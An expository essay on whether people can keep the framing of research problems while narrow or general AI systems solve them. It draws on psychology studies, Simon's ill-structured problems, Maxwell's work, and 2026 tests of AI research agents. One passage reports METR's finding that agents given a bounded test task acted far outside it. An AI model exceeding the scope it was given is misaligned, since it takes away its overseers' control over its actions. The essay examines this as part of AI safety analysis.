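Psychologists have studied how people frame problems, which they call problem finding. Jacob Getzels, at the University of Chicago, distinguished presented problems, where the problem, the method and the standard for a good solution are known, from discovered problems, where someone has to work out all three. He and Csikszentmihalyi tested the idea on 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago and published the results in 1971.

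Each student came alone to a studio with 27 objects on a table, among them a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat and a gear shift. He arranged the ones he liked on a second table and made a drawing, while an observer took notes and photographs. The researchers scored how many objects he handled before he began to draw, how unusual his choices were, and how closely he explored them. A student got one point for exploration if he only moved an object to the second table, and five if he felt its weight or texture and experimented with it. Three more scores covered the drawing, including one for how late its final structure appeared.

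Five artists and critics rated each drawing for originality, craftsmanship and overall value, without knowing who had drawn it. Students who had explored more before drawing produced drawings the judges rated as more original, but not better crafted. This fits the idea that finding a problem and executing a solution are different skills.

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Agreement between judges was poor, with average correlations of 0.31 on originality and 0.22 on craftsmanship, although pooling the five judges' ratings raised reliability to 0.69 and 0.58. Across the drawings, ratings for originality and craftsmanship correlated at 0.76, so the judges barely distinguished the two qualities that the result depends on. Exploration before drawing also correlated only weakly (0.34) with changing course while drawing, so problem finding looks less like a single ability.

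The students' later careers gave the theory some support. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, the researchers traced 27 of them five years after graduation, and eight of the 11 who had done the least problem finding had left art. Sawyer, a former student of Csikszentmihalyi, also says each student had one hour to draw, but the 1971 paper reports no time limit. *Problem finding in art*, a blog post by the art school HKU, mentions a 1985 replication with middle-school writers. After 18 years, however, Csikszentmihalyi found that some of the most promising artists in the wider project worked in real estate or remodelled old houses. Women had outscored men on the project's creativity tests, yet none had become known professionally, while at least half a dozen men were establishing themselves. He concluded that creative success depends heavily on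 who judges the work and what tradition it joins.

Kovar's literature review in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success* (1983) adds that the studio task was artificial, so nobody knows whether the students would have painted differently elsewhere. It also describes a study more relevant to general thinking. In 1975 the psychologist Patricia Arlin compared people's ability to raise good general questions with their command of what Jean Piaget called formal operations, the abstract reasoning he considered the last stage of mental development. All her best questioners had reached that stage, but many people who had reached it were not good questioners. Arlin proposed that problem finding was a later stage.

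Other psychologists disputed this. One critic argued that better questions might reflect better content in someone's thinking rather than a new structure. Kovar points out that many of Arlin's middling questioners had not reached formal operations. Even on Arlin's own reading, the result gives little support to the hope that solvers can be narrow. It suggests that framing takes everything solving takes and more, but the solving ability she measured was itself general, and people can apply it to almost any subject.

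### Wolf's straight-A student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, draws on his own career to argue for the importance of asking questions. He excelled at school because he could predict what examiners would ask. When he began a doctorate, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, who could invent only minor variations on known theories and found it hard to doubt what he had learned. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf argued that AI developers were building the same kind of student, and he expected current trends to produce "a country of yes-men on servers". The developers' hardest tests consist of difficult questions with definite answers that somebody already knows. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun against nearly everything he could have read.

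Wolf anticipated an objection based on the game of Go. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by move 37 of the second game, which experts had thought no human would play. Wolf called the move a straight-A answer to a problem defined by the rules, and said that something on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go. He repeated the comparison to Fortune (2025), saying that the scientific equivalent of inventing Go is asking truly original questions.

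A defender of AI solvers could reply that the scientists in Wolf's examples reached their strange new questions by working on existing ones. Einstein arrived at special relativity while trying to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism, a problem other physicists were also working on. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, whom Wolf credits with asking whether a bacterial defence system could edit genes, came to that question by working out how one of the system's proteins cuts DNA. A machine that solves enough problems might reach such questions in the same way.

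Wolf also judges AI by whether it can make the kind of discovery that he thinks happens once or twice a year. People could get many new medicines without any discoveries of that kind. He also partly blames incentives, since developers reward models for being helpful and compliant. If that is the cause, different training might fix the problem, and Wolf doesn't show that asking questions requires a kind of thinking that solving them lacks.

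### What the solver needs

So framing probably needs broad knowledge, even if it needs no special faculty. The safety argument also needs a separate claim, that solving can be done without general world-modelling cognition. The solver is the part that someone has to build, and Rob Bensinger's worry is about a machine that can think this way. A chemist already has a model of laboratories, budgets and rivals, and using it to frame a problem doesn't make her a new danger.

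Whether framing a problem takes general thinking is a separate question from whether solving it does, though people often assume that if the framing needs it, the solving does not. A problem may need a great deal of general thinking at both stages, and then keeping the framing for humans would not make the AI that solves it any safer. If neither stage needed it, laboratories could give both to narrow systems, and this safety argument would give people no reason to keep the framing. The safety of the AI therefore depends on how much general thinking the solving takes, while the claim about framing bears on which job people should keep.

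STAHLp and AI Feynman have no information about the world outside their equations, which seems to show that solving can be narrow. But Chalmers, French and Hofstadter's objection applies here too. The programs could be so simple because their makers knew the answer and prepared the problem accordingly. A scientist facing an open question can't prepare it that thoroughly, so the solver may have to make some of the choices that STAHLp's makers made with hindsight.

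A precise statement of a problem doesn't guarantee that a narrow system can solve it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It was clear that a valid proof or a counterexample would settle it, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find a proof, and Andrew Wiles's relies on elliptic curves and modular forms, which the statement doesn't mention. The proof didn't require knowledge of laboratories or politics, so a system that knew only mathematics might have found it. Narrow knowledge is less likely to be enough in medicine. A health agency could fix in advance the trial that a cancer drug must pass, but finding the drug might still require understanding tumours, toxicity, manufacturing and whether patients will keep taking the pills.

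The record of recent AI doesn't settle the question either. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI succeeds where people have stated a problem well and fixed its constraints beforehand, which supports the claim that framing is hard for machines. But the agents it discusses are built on large language models, which have learned from text on almost every subject. Their success on a well-stated problem can't show that a system without that breadth would have solved it.

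AlphaFold 2 is much better evidence, because it predicted structures that its makers didn't know, and it did so without general knowledge. Battleday and Gershman trace its success largely to the choice of problem. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had proposed that a protein's sequence alone determines its shape under normal conditions in the body. Explaining how a chain folds remained very hard. DeepMind's researchers set out to predict only the final shape, so they could use the huge databases of related sequences from other organisms. Those sequences contain evidence about the finished structure but little about how it forms.

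The solver could therefore be narrow because people had found a version of the problem that a narrow solver could handle. The drawback is that AlphaFold 2 has no model of folding to use when related sequences are scarce, as with antibodies, or when a new mutation changes the protein's shape. For those cases, researchers need either another clever restatement of the problem or a solver that models more of the underlying physics.

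## Can a hard problem be split into well-posed parts and given to a narrow system?

People can frame problems and leave the solving to machines only if the framing stays fixed once the solving begins. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) gives reasons to doubt that it does. It lists six features of a well-structured problem, including a definite test for any proposed solution and ways to represent every state the solver might pass through and any knowledge it might gain while working.

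Hardly any real problem has all six. Someone looking for a proof in formal logic may borrow an idea from a different proof, or reason about the logic from outside it, and nobody can list these resources beforehand. The search is well-posed, because a program can check whether a proof is valid, but Simon wouldn't call it well structured if the solver can bring in new resources. Chess is well structured for a single move, but over a whole game the opponent keeps making unexpected moves, so the player has to keep redefining the problem.

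Simon's main example is an architect designing a house, a job he calls "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". The client supplies a number of rooms and a budget, but nobody has a test for a good house or a list of every material and shape to consider. Thinking about the house leads the architect to the structure, then the utilities, then the heating. By then he has the definite problem of keeping the rooms at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside and the walls lose heat at a known rate.

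But the small problems affect each other. A later decision can undo an earlier solution, and the architect may not notice, because he has forgotten why he chose it. Simon found the same pattern in an old account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships. Each group of experts got a fairly self-contained task, such as the engines or the guns. Near the end, their requirements turned out to overlap, and some fourteen departments had to agree on compromises at round-table conferences. A good split keeps such clashes few, but the Admiralty's experts discovered the clashes only by designing the parts.

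Simon then describes a machine that could work like the architect. One part solves the current small problem. Another monitors the work, retrieves relevant facts from a large memory, and interrupts to change the problem. He meant both parts to be software, but a defender of the division of labour could give the second job to a person. Framing and solving would then be separate jobs but no longer separate stages, so the person would have to stay for the whole project. Their workload would depend on how often the problem changed.

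Simon thought framing was ordinary problem solving, so he saw no reason to reserve it for people. Reed (2016) reviewed the later research in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* and largely agreed, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems become more ill structured. Simon accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem and only a fraction into solving what results, but he denied that structuring is all the real work. If it were, he and Allen Newell had argued, the second puzzle of a familiar kind would pose no problem.

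### Maxwell's idle wheels

The history of physics has a good example of a problem that changed because of attempts to solve it. Michael Faraday had moved copper wires around magnets, recorded the currents this produced, and described the results as lines of magnetic force. He hadn't found what caused them. James Clerk Maxwell took up the question in the middle of the nineteenth century. Battleday and Gershman describe his route, drawing on Nancy Nersessian's study of his work:

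1. Maxwell limited the problem to Faraday's lines of force and the currents induced by magnets. He described them with the mathematics of stresses in a continuous medium.
2. To explain magnetism, he modelled it as a vortex. He took the equations for the mechanical force a vortex would exert and replaced the mechanical quantities with magnetic ones, which let him calculate the magnetic force at any point.
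3. When he filled the whole medium with vortices, the model failed, because neighbouring vortices would rub against each other.
4. The friction reminded him of the idle wheels that engineers place between turning gears. He put small particles between the vortices to do the same job.
5. The particles turned out to be a good model of electric current. He therefore widened the problem to include currents, which meant letting the particles travel through conductors and spin without friction.
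6. He went on to include static electricity and the polarisation of light.

Nobody could have posed the final problem at the start. Currents came into the model because a repair for friction happened to resemble them.

A narrow solver could have done some of this work, such as calculating the forces from the vortex equations. But if Maxwell had asked it only for the magnetic force at each point, it would have returned correct numbers and he would have had no reason to think about friction. The people who frame a problem therefore need to see how a solution works and where it breaks down, which may not be clear from a good score. They also need to know about things outside the problem's field, such as gearboxes in Maxwell's case.

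Maxwell was one exceptional physicist, and Battleday and Gershman chose him to support their claim that scientists keep moving between creating problems and solving them. Because he did both jobs himself, his example doesn't show that two parties couldn't have passed the problem back and forth, as the Admiralty's departments did.

Some problems need to be framed only once. After DeepMind's researchers restated the folding problem, AlphaFold 2 could work on a fixed target. AI agents have also beaten human experts at several engineering tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model more efficiently. In these cases the score remains the right one whatever the solver learns. A predicted protein structure is good if its atoms lie where experimenters measured them, for example. Maxwell had no score that would remain right as he learned more. A model that fitted all the magnetic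 data would have fully met his original measure of success, so he could have stopped before he reached electric currents.

### Seven hundred questions from Erdős

Pure mathematics should be the easiest field in which to finish framing a problem before solving starts, because mathematicians state problems more exactly than researchers in other fields do. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities gave the 700 then marked "Open" to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

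| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers its own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem other than the one Erdős had meant to pose, and often the unintended version was trivial. Some problem statements contained a copying error or left out a condition, but more often the wording was ambiguous. Mathematicians use "convolution" and "completeness" in more than one sense, for example. The researchers could have avoided that part of the failure by giving Aletheia the conventions explained on Bloom's site.

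Other gaps were much harder to see. Problem 75 asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) exists. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution. The team learned that the problem statement was wrong only after consulting outside experts. The website had copied it from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem, though he stated it correctly elsewhere. In a stronger version of the question, the missing condition was a limit on the number of points in the graph.

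A proof checker can establish that a proof follows from a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether the statement expresses the question that mathematicians care about. Feng and colleagues found that making this judgment and searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the mathematics.

The true share of defective statements is probably lower than four in five. A solver given 700 problems is most likely to solve those that a mistake or an odd reading has made easy, so defective statements are overrepresented among the ones it solves. The same bias will affect anyone who gives a strong solver a long list of questions and looks only at the ones it answers.

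Nine of the 13 good answers were to problems that had already been solved. Aletheia located the published solution to five of these and apparently found its own for the other four. The remaining four answers seem to be new, though two settle only one part of a multi-part problem, and none would make a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and many of the 700 problems may not have been open.

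The study can also be read as supporting the division of labour. People learned from Aletheia's empty answers what they had failed to specify, and the team plans to propose corrected statements of those problems. But this relied on expert mathematicians who examined the answers and could tell empty ones from good ones. In a field where answers are tested in clinical trials, finding out that the question was wrong would take years.

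### When people supply only the question

Most scientific questions are much less precisely defined than an Erdős problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people choose such a question and leave the rest to AI. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each group wrote out its paper's central question without hinting at an answer. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was trained on.

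An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done the engineering, needing help with only one software fault. They surveyed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their opening hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

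The agents lacked a sense of how much evidence it takes to give up an idea. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped them when the tests failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent had rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with over 100 hours left, and never tried a fundamentally different one. It decided that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

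The two agents also couldn't tell a fatal criticism from a small one. AI reviewers of their drafts found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them next to trivial complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They often reran experiments, but neither threw out a failing project and started again, though both had the time and money to do it.

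People had made three of the six framing decisions by choosing the aim, the area and the question. The agents failed at the other three, which were choosing the data and measures, splitting the work into parts and deciding when to revise. The second agent even changed the question from how to build a detector to whether one is possible. Even when people set the question, the solver can still reframe it, and the reframing may simply happen out of sight and be done badly.

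These results call for caution because two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the question their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They also disagree about whether to call the failure poor judgment, a lack of creativity or something else. A rerun of the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, although that agent did find a real-world dataset. Developers have since released stronger models, so the rejections of work by mid-2026 systems may not apply to later ones.

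A different experiment suggests that some of the missing persistence can come from outside the agent. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used Station, a simulated research community they had built, in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. They gave the agents the main question from each of three published machine-learning papers and the materials needed to study it, but withheld the findings. They had divided each paper's findings into about ten smaller discoveries, and counted how many the agents rediscovered without web access.

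The agents recovered 62.7% on average, while two other research systems with the same experiment time recovered between 14% and 21%. Two additions to Station seem to have helped. A supervising agent kept the others on their chosen direction for a fixed period, and regular prompts had them consider whether a human researcher would find their work important. Removing both lowered the recovery rate from 75.8% to 57.9% on one question, which was whether a program trained on a box-pushing puzzle makes plans.

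One agent had been studying how the box-pushing program keeps track of walls and corridors, which has little to do with planning. After one of the prompts, it applied the same method to the boxes, which move, and so returned to the question of planning. This is a small example of good reframing without human intervention.

When the agents chose their own smaller questions, though, they drifted towards easy ones. In the third task, they had to work out how a type of neural network represents time and forgets old information. They often tried to improve the network's memory instead, because that gave them a score to raise. They recovered only 41.9% of the findings on this task, and hardly any of the explanations of how some networks suddenly drop outdated information. Du and Chung had supplied a trained model to examine for the other two tasks but not for this one, so they had already done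 a little of the framing for those two.

An author of the box-pushing paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside its findings, and gave 18 of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. Most were about details that would reveal little about the main question. These ratings are one person's opinion, and Chung himself co-wrote that paper. The recovery rate is also limited, because it counts only what the original researchers found and gives agents no credit for a good result those researchers missed. It is also a lower standard than the one Kirgis's graders used, since an agent can recover a finding without writing a publishable paper.

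Both experiments suggest that an agent given a broad question will split it into definite smaller ones, but will favour those it can test quickly or score easily. For the division of labour to produce good science, people would therefore have to do much of the splitting themselves, or at least review it as the work goes on. Du and Chung agree that light human steering could help, but they consider it a drawback because a system that depends on people can't grow as fast.

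### The best solvers are now general

Even if people can produce a series of well-posed problems, the safety argument still depends on narrow systems solving them, but in mathematics the strongest solvers have become more general.

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, show the shift from narrow systems to general-purpose ones. In July 2024, DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics, had solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. People had first translated the problems by hand into a formal language. A year later, an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six within the contest's time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Former medallists graded the proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Gemini Deep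 Think got the same score, with official certification.

General models also lead on harder material. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In September 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from Tier 4, the hardest level, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 recent claims about open problems, many of them credited to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude and Gemini, but doesn't present the list as a definite count of open problems solved.

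Even the specialised systems are less narrow than they look. Aletheia, a mathematics agent, is built from a general model with added checking procedures, and AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model. Such systems are specialised in their use, but they may still contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry, computer security and human behaviour.

In August 2026, the AI evaluation group METR reported that in July, agents that OpenAI had given a bounded test task had acted far outside it. Giving a general system an exact question therefore doesn't by itself confine the system to that question, and people still have to control everything else it can do.

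None of this proves that mathematics requires a general solver. The olympiad results are a year apart, and AI methods of every kind improved in that year. Developers have also spent far more on general models, which have a much larger market, than on provers. A narrow prover might have done just as well with the same funding.

### What a narrow solver would cost

Defenders of this division of labor can reply that narrow solvers could still be built, even though they are out of fashion. One drawback is that they would take more preparation than general models. A general model can read a question as a mathematician would write it, whereas the narrow systems of 2024 needed people to translate it into a formal language first. Each new kind of problem would also need its own format, training data and way of scoring answers. AlphaFold could learn from protein structures that biologists had already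 measured for other reasons, but few fields have a comparable dataset.

A narrow solver would also have less to draw on. Formal proof languages such as Lean cover only a tiny part of published mathematics, as Feng and colleagues point out, so a system confined to Lean can't use most of what mathematicians know. Aletheia's solutions often depended on that literature. A laboratory could translate more of it into Lean, perhaps with the help of a general model. This would be slow and expensive, but it would only have to be done once, and a proof checker could then test the solver's work so that people wouldn't have to trust the solver.

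The reply is strongest in fields where people have a measure of success that will stay accurate and either many examples or an exact way to generate more. Protein structure prediction and board games meet these conditions. Formal mathematics may too, since a proof checker can reliably check any number of proofs. In these fields, society could probably keep using narrow solvers, with some loss of speed and convenience.

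The reply is much weaker for questions like the two that Kirgis's agents failed to answer. The hard part there was deciding what to measure and when a result meant anything, so there was no fixed target to train a narrow system on. People could split such a project into well-posed pieces and give each to a separate program, but they would then be doing most of the research. The programs would be more like laboratory instruments than the artificial scientists that companies hope to build. Much of medicine is like this. A program can predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, but people would still have to choose the protein, notice that the animal tests are misleading and decide to try another approach.

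A cheaper compromise is to keep the general model and weaken it where it is most dangerous. Anthropic limited what its Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the company's strongest system. A developer could do the same for computer security or virology and leave the model's mathematics and chemistry intact. The result would be a much more capable scientific solver than a narrow system, at little extra cost. But a limited general model can still model most of the world, including the people using it, so the developer would be relying on the limits to hold. AlphaFold 2 doesn't need such limits because it never had the other abilities.

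## How well can AI systems choose and formulate research questions?

If AI systems framed problems badly, laboratories would leave the framing to people without being told to. Since at least 2024, researchers have been testing how well AI frames problems. Most tests cover only one or two of the six framing decisions, and most concern AI research itself, where an agent can run its experiments on a computer.

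In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto enlisted more than 100 researchers in language processing to compare a language model's research ideas with those of experts. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. The same team later had researchers carry out both sets of ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared, as Fujimura recounts in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026).

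Mario Krenn, a physicist who founded the Artificial Scientist Lab at a Max Planck institute in Germany, trained an AI on millions of papers and had it suggest personalised research ideas to his colleagues. More than 100 scientists rated the ideas, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*. Most ideas got 1 out of 5, but about a quarter got a 4 or 5, meaning interesting or very interesting. Krenn doubted that he could produce so many interesting ideas himself. That success rate is useful to a scientist who picks from the list, but much less useful to a machine that has to pick for itself. Si's second study also suggests that some of the well-rated ideas would disappoint when tried.

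### Choosing a question within a given area

Ko Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, asked an AI agent in a sentence or two to work on, roughly, societal problems that researchers can study with open data. The agent then found the question, did the study and wrote the paper. In earlier demonstrations of automated research, people had usually chosen a narrower area and picked which papers to show, but Fujimura reported all five runs of the finished system.

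The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, followed a written procedure:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind and mark them as obvious.
2. List at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and describe what each one can do without naming it.
3. Find people outside computer science who couldn't make some judgment because they lacked that ability, and write at least 12 questions about such cases.
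4. Repair or discard questions that fail any of six checks, such as whether the answer already follows from definitions and whether each possible answer would change somebody's decision.
5. Score the questions, get a critique of the best five from a different AI model, and choose one.

Over the five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. It took 33 to 72 minutes to settle on a topic. In one run, it asked whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water regimes. In another, it asked how tightly published forecasts for single places limit the probability that several places will exceed a temperature threshold together. Each run ended in a complete paper, and a reviewing AI reproduced the numbers in every first draft.

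Nobody suggested or vetoed a question, so in that sense the agent made the third framing decision alone. But Fujimura had written about 2,400 words of instructions on how to find a good question, and the six checks overlap with Ross King's list of what a useful question needs. An agent without such help may do much worse. In the first development run, which had no set research area or selection procedure, the agent considered two candidates, chose a classical problem in probability and finished in about 12 minutes.

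The agent's questions changed most when Fujimura changed the sentences that set the research area. When the instructions named computer science as the field, seven of the 15 candidates in one run concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions had imposed limits of this kind on the run, so the agent had apparently taken these topics from its own working conditions. Fujimura then removed the mention of computer science and added one sentence that suggested societal problems and open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidates concerned societal problems, and the agent chose to study how water companies and agencies monitor PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water.

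This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the same revision also barred the agent from taking topics from its resource limits and changed the paper's intended audience. Even so, the result suggests that a person who keeps only the choice of area can still have a great deal of influence while writing very little.

Within the area, the agents' 77 candidates were less varied than their number suggests. Four of the five chosen studies used satellite embeddings, which are compact numerical descriptions of what each patch of land looked like over a year. Fujimura blames this partly on the procedure, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against. But that can't explain why the first "obvious" question in every run was about heat, since the agent wrote those questions before it had listed any technologies.

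Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the final papers. Both gave good marks for correctness, but their average scores for novelty were only 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the study's design made the main answer partly predictable. Fujimura hasn't calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so their scores could be too high or too low. The sample is also small and covers only one research model. Fujimura decided to count the pilot run as one of the five runs after seeing later results.

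In *rTaste* (2026), Art Kanke of the University of Minnesota found a similar pattern with more models. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments to show whether a new research direction deserved a larger study. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies, which produced 415 experiments. A separate AI ran nearly all of them.

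According to three AI reviewers, 66% of the experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Kanke had also asked the six models to list obvious follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the experiments matched something on those lists. For one paper, the four larger models listed the same check first in all eight attempts.

AI judges rated 194 of the models' proposed experiments as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious. Kanke did not give human researchers the same task, and they might also have proposed mostly obvious next steps.

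### Matching what a field goes on to study

Another way to test an AI's questions is to compare them with the ones scientists went on to ask. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research proposals based on the literature of four fields as it stood at the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers people published between January and August 2026. The fields were machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (programs that learn to predict how an environment will change).

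A language model summarised each proposal and each paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged, heading by heading, whether a proposal and a paper agreed. Rare agreements count for more. If a share p of the human papers agree with a closely related human paper on some heading, a match under that heading gets the weight

w = −log₂ p.

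Among human papers on machine learning systems, 28.3% shared a problem with a related paper and 4.0% shared an approach. Rarer matches get more weight, so a shared problem has a weight of about 1.8 and a shared approach has a weight of about 4.6, roughly two and a half times as much.

Human papers don't match one another much on this scale either, scoring between 10.5% and 13.9% depending on the field. The agents reached 18% of that human level on average, and did better on the literature they cited, at 26%.

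Zhong and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon 375B. They tested no OpenAI models and no flagship models from Anthropic or Google, so the 18% is weak evidence about the best systems. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they could search only papers published through 2025, while a person who published in August 2026 could have read everything published that spring. Each group of agents usually had just 300 proposals, compared with as many as 5,188 human papers. But when two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were papers, their scores rose only slightly.

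Better models may not score higher on IdeaTaste. The two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, and the four newer ones about 14%. A high score also doesn't mean a model has good ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Perhaps vague proposals are easier to match.

In automated research, DeepSeek's agents took up most of the tasks and methods found in human work when they had an assigned topic and could see one another's work, but they rarely arrived at the same approach. In machine learning systems, with an assigned topic, their proposals shared a problem with 1.77% of the human papers and a research plan with 0.04%. Human papers shared problems with one another 28.3% of the time and research plans 7.2% of the time, so DeepSeek's rate was about 6% of the human rate for problems and less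 than 1% for plans.

One of the 2026 papers, for example, deals with language models that consist of many "experts". A computer running such a model loses time whenever it has to fetch an expert that isn't in fast memory. The human researchers retrained the part of the model that selects experts so that it favoured recently used ones. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B had found the same problem, but proposed predicting which experts the model would need and fetching them early, without changing the model. That might work too, and the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

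Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle more with deciding how to pursue a problem than with knowing what to work on. If so, machines might not automate solving before framing, because they would be closer to people at finding a worthwhile problem than at turning it into a workable plan. The evidence for this is thin, because Zhong and colleagues published the breakdown by heading for just two models, and only DeepSeek fell further behind people on the concrete parts. Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human level under every heading.

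Approaches and research plans also contain framing decisions, such as how to represent the problem, what to measure and how to split up the work. The result therefore fits the more limited prediction that AI will become good at choosing areas and problems before it becomes good at choosing how to represent problems and split them into parts. Laboratories that gave AI the tasks it does best would then hand over some of the largest framing decisions first.

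Eleven human reviewers saw the same weakness in the plans. They read 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the proposals 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on whether the idea was likely to succeed.

### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

AI has done best in a test where people had already chosen the problem. That test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks come from AI research, in areas such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences.

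Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure judgment separately from programming skill, so they split the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model they are testing, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

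To get a baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 human experts to play the Researcher under the same conditions, with the same Coder but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The comparison with a model uses the lower of the two final scores, s:

compute multiplier = (chip hours the expert needed to reach s) / (chip hours the model needed to reach s).

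If an expert finishes a 40-hour run with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers across runs and tasks. For the newest models, they measure the multiplier relative to an earlier Claude model, then convert it to a multiplier relative to humans.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, so recent models are improving mainly in how quickly they reach a good result.

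This is good evidence that AI can match experts at one part of research taste, but almost no evidence about how well it chooses problems. Jaffe and Sherburn set the aim, the area, the question and the measure of success, and left the Researcher to split the work into experiments and decide when to change course. They also chose tasks that give quick and clear feedback, which most research doesn't.

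One version of the test does cover another framing decision, how to measure progress. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they scored submissions and withheld the practice scores, so the model had to find its own measure. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts never tried this version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

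In nearly every run, both models responded by building their own test data. Opus 4.5 usually held out some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data to be. Choosing a substitute for a hidden measure is close to what scientists do when they frame a problem, and Opus 5.0 seems to have done this more sensibly.

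The models were weaker at deciding what a result meant. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Similarly, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up ideas on very little evidence.

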